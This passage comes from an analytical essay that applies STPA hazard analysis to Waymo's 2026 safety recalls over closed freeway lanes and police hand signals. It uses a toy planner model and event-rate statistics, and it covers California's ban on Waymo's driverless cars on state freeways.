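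A suitable unsafe control action would be *the driving system steers into a freeway lane when that lane is closed to traffic* [H-1, H-2]. The loss scenario is harder to specify because Waymo said the cars put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

Failing to recognise the zone points to perception, and wrong priorities point to planning. A toy model shows why the behaviour of the car alone can't separate them. Suppose the planner moves into the next lane whenever

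$$p\,C_z<C_h,$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, $C_z$ the penalty for entering a closed lane, and $C_h$ the penalty for staying near some other hazard. Let $C_h$ be 3. A car with $p=0.2$ and $C_z=10$ enters the closed lane, because $2<3$. It has failed to recognise the closure. A car with $p=0.9$ and $C_z=2.2$ also enters, because $1.98<3$. It has recognised the closure perfectly well and ranked it too low. (Waymo's system need not compute anything like this.)

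Engineers could tell the two apart by making the closure more obvious, say with twice as many cones, and leaving the other hazard unchanged. As $p$ approaches 1, the car that had failed to recognise the closure stays out, while the car with the wrong priorities still drives in. Waymo can run such tests on its own recordings, but outsiders can't, and the public record does not show whether perception or planning was at fault in the Bay Area events.

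The wording is firmer for Phoenix, where the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. Still, the network may have missed the signs, or it may have detected them without the rest of the system connecting them to the ramp. Another recall filing is much clearer. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, so the detection worked but the response was inadequate.

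Each explanation of the closed lanes comes with its own assumption.

| Explanation | Possible environmental assumption | Where it might sit |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not recognise the closure | Closures on the road look like the closures in the training data. | Data assumption or learned dependency |
| The system ranks another hazard higher | An empty lane is a safe place to go. | A planning rule, or a dependency learned from recorded driving |
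| The company does not warn the car of a planned closure | Nobody closes a ramp without the operations team knowing. | Stated assumption, if anyone wrote it down |

These are guesses. I favour the entry about empty lanes, because a closed lane is often the emptiest part of a busy freeway. A planner that has learned to avoid other vehicles would tend to choose that lane, even though it is empty because it is closed. A review of cone detection alone would also miss this assumption.

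### The officer who disappears from view

In November, Waymo filed two more recalls on the same day, each of which appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes. The other concerned police hand signals and followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

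The unsafe control action is then that *the driving system commands the car to move off when an officer has stopped it and has not released it*. In the most likely loss scenario, the car recognises the signal and stops, a passing vehicle blocks its view of the officer, and its process model loses the instruction. The assumption would be that *an officer remains visible for as long as the instruction applies*.

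That is the reverse of the flaw in Mars Polar Lander, whose software kept a touchdown signal after it was no longer true. In both cases the problem is how long a controller should keep a piece of feedback, and an analyst using Thomas's prompts on process models has a good chance of asking about that without knowing anything about the network. This failure suits STPA best of all those discussed here. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's engineers had written a rule that let the instruction lapse or the network had learned to treat an empty junction as permission.

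Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed this recall. At the end of the month, it still had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

### From the June remedy to the November recall

The check against hindsight gives an unusually clear result for Waymo. The company's 2017 list included work zones, police officers directing traffic and unexpected road closures. By November 2026 it had also described the closed-lane problem in a federal filing, so the condition was not obvious only in hindsight.

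Waymo's amended filing with NHTSA, dated 2 July, describes updated software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. Together, these changes address all three explanations in the table. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and completed the update on 29 June.

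Rivers reports that the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman pointed out that the incidents came after the spring's restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities.

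The pattern began before the June recall. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the Phoenix events the day after the five cars drove in, a prompt example of what Leveson calls assumption checking. It restricted freeway driving until new measures for closures were in place. The incursions by the seven cars followed in May. Waymo had identified the condition and acted on it in April, and it acted again in June, but it was still recording incursions in November.

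One reason may be that the June filing names the condition narrowly, as "freeway construction zones". A police traffic break closes the whole carriageway with no cones, signs or workers, only patrol cars driving slowly across the lanes. Waymo's June software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The constraint *do not enter a lane that is closed to traffic*, derived from the unsafe control action above, would cover closures marked by cones, patrol cars or a fire crew's hose. STPA has an advantage here because it starts from the unsafe action and not from the appearance of the scene. The filing's narrow wording does not explain Burlingame, though, which was a construction closure of the kind that the June remedy was for.

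The event counts are not enough to estimate whether the remedy reduced the problem. The number of described events fell only from 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May to 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but the fleet had grown, and the number of closures that the cars passed safely is missing for both periods. The events were also not all independent. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May because they ran the same software in the same area, so the 13 events are closer to three independent ones.

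The 11 incidents would mean that the cars entered about 1.1% of closures if they encountered 1,000 in the autumn period, or 0.011% if they encountered 100,000. Waymo presumably knows how many they encountered. Its engineers would need about 30,000 independent closures without an incursion to show that the rate is below 0.01%, according to the earlier formula for encounters without a miss.

Keeping the cars off freeways has plainly worked. Waymo used this restriction in the spring and is using it again as the interim remedy. In hazard analysis terms, the company has removed the condition from the ODD because it could not yet show that the system handles it. This control is legitimate and effective, but it does not use anything the company may have learned about why the cars drove in.

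In a similar case, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) in December 2025 because its cars would stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated the affected cars. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. The inquiry has not reached a finding.

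None of this makes Waymo's cars unsafe overall. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But an average over all driving can easily hide failures in rare conditions such as lane closures, where the people behind the cones would be at risk. Before it reopens the freeways to Waymo, California wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department's public statements do not specify how many closures would count as proof.
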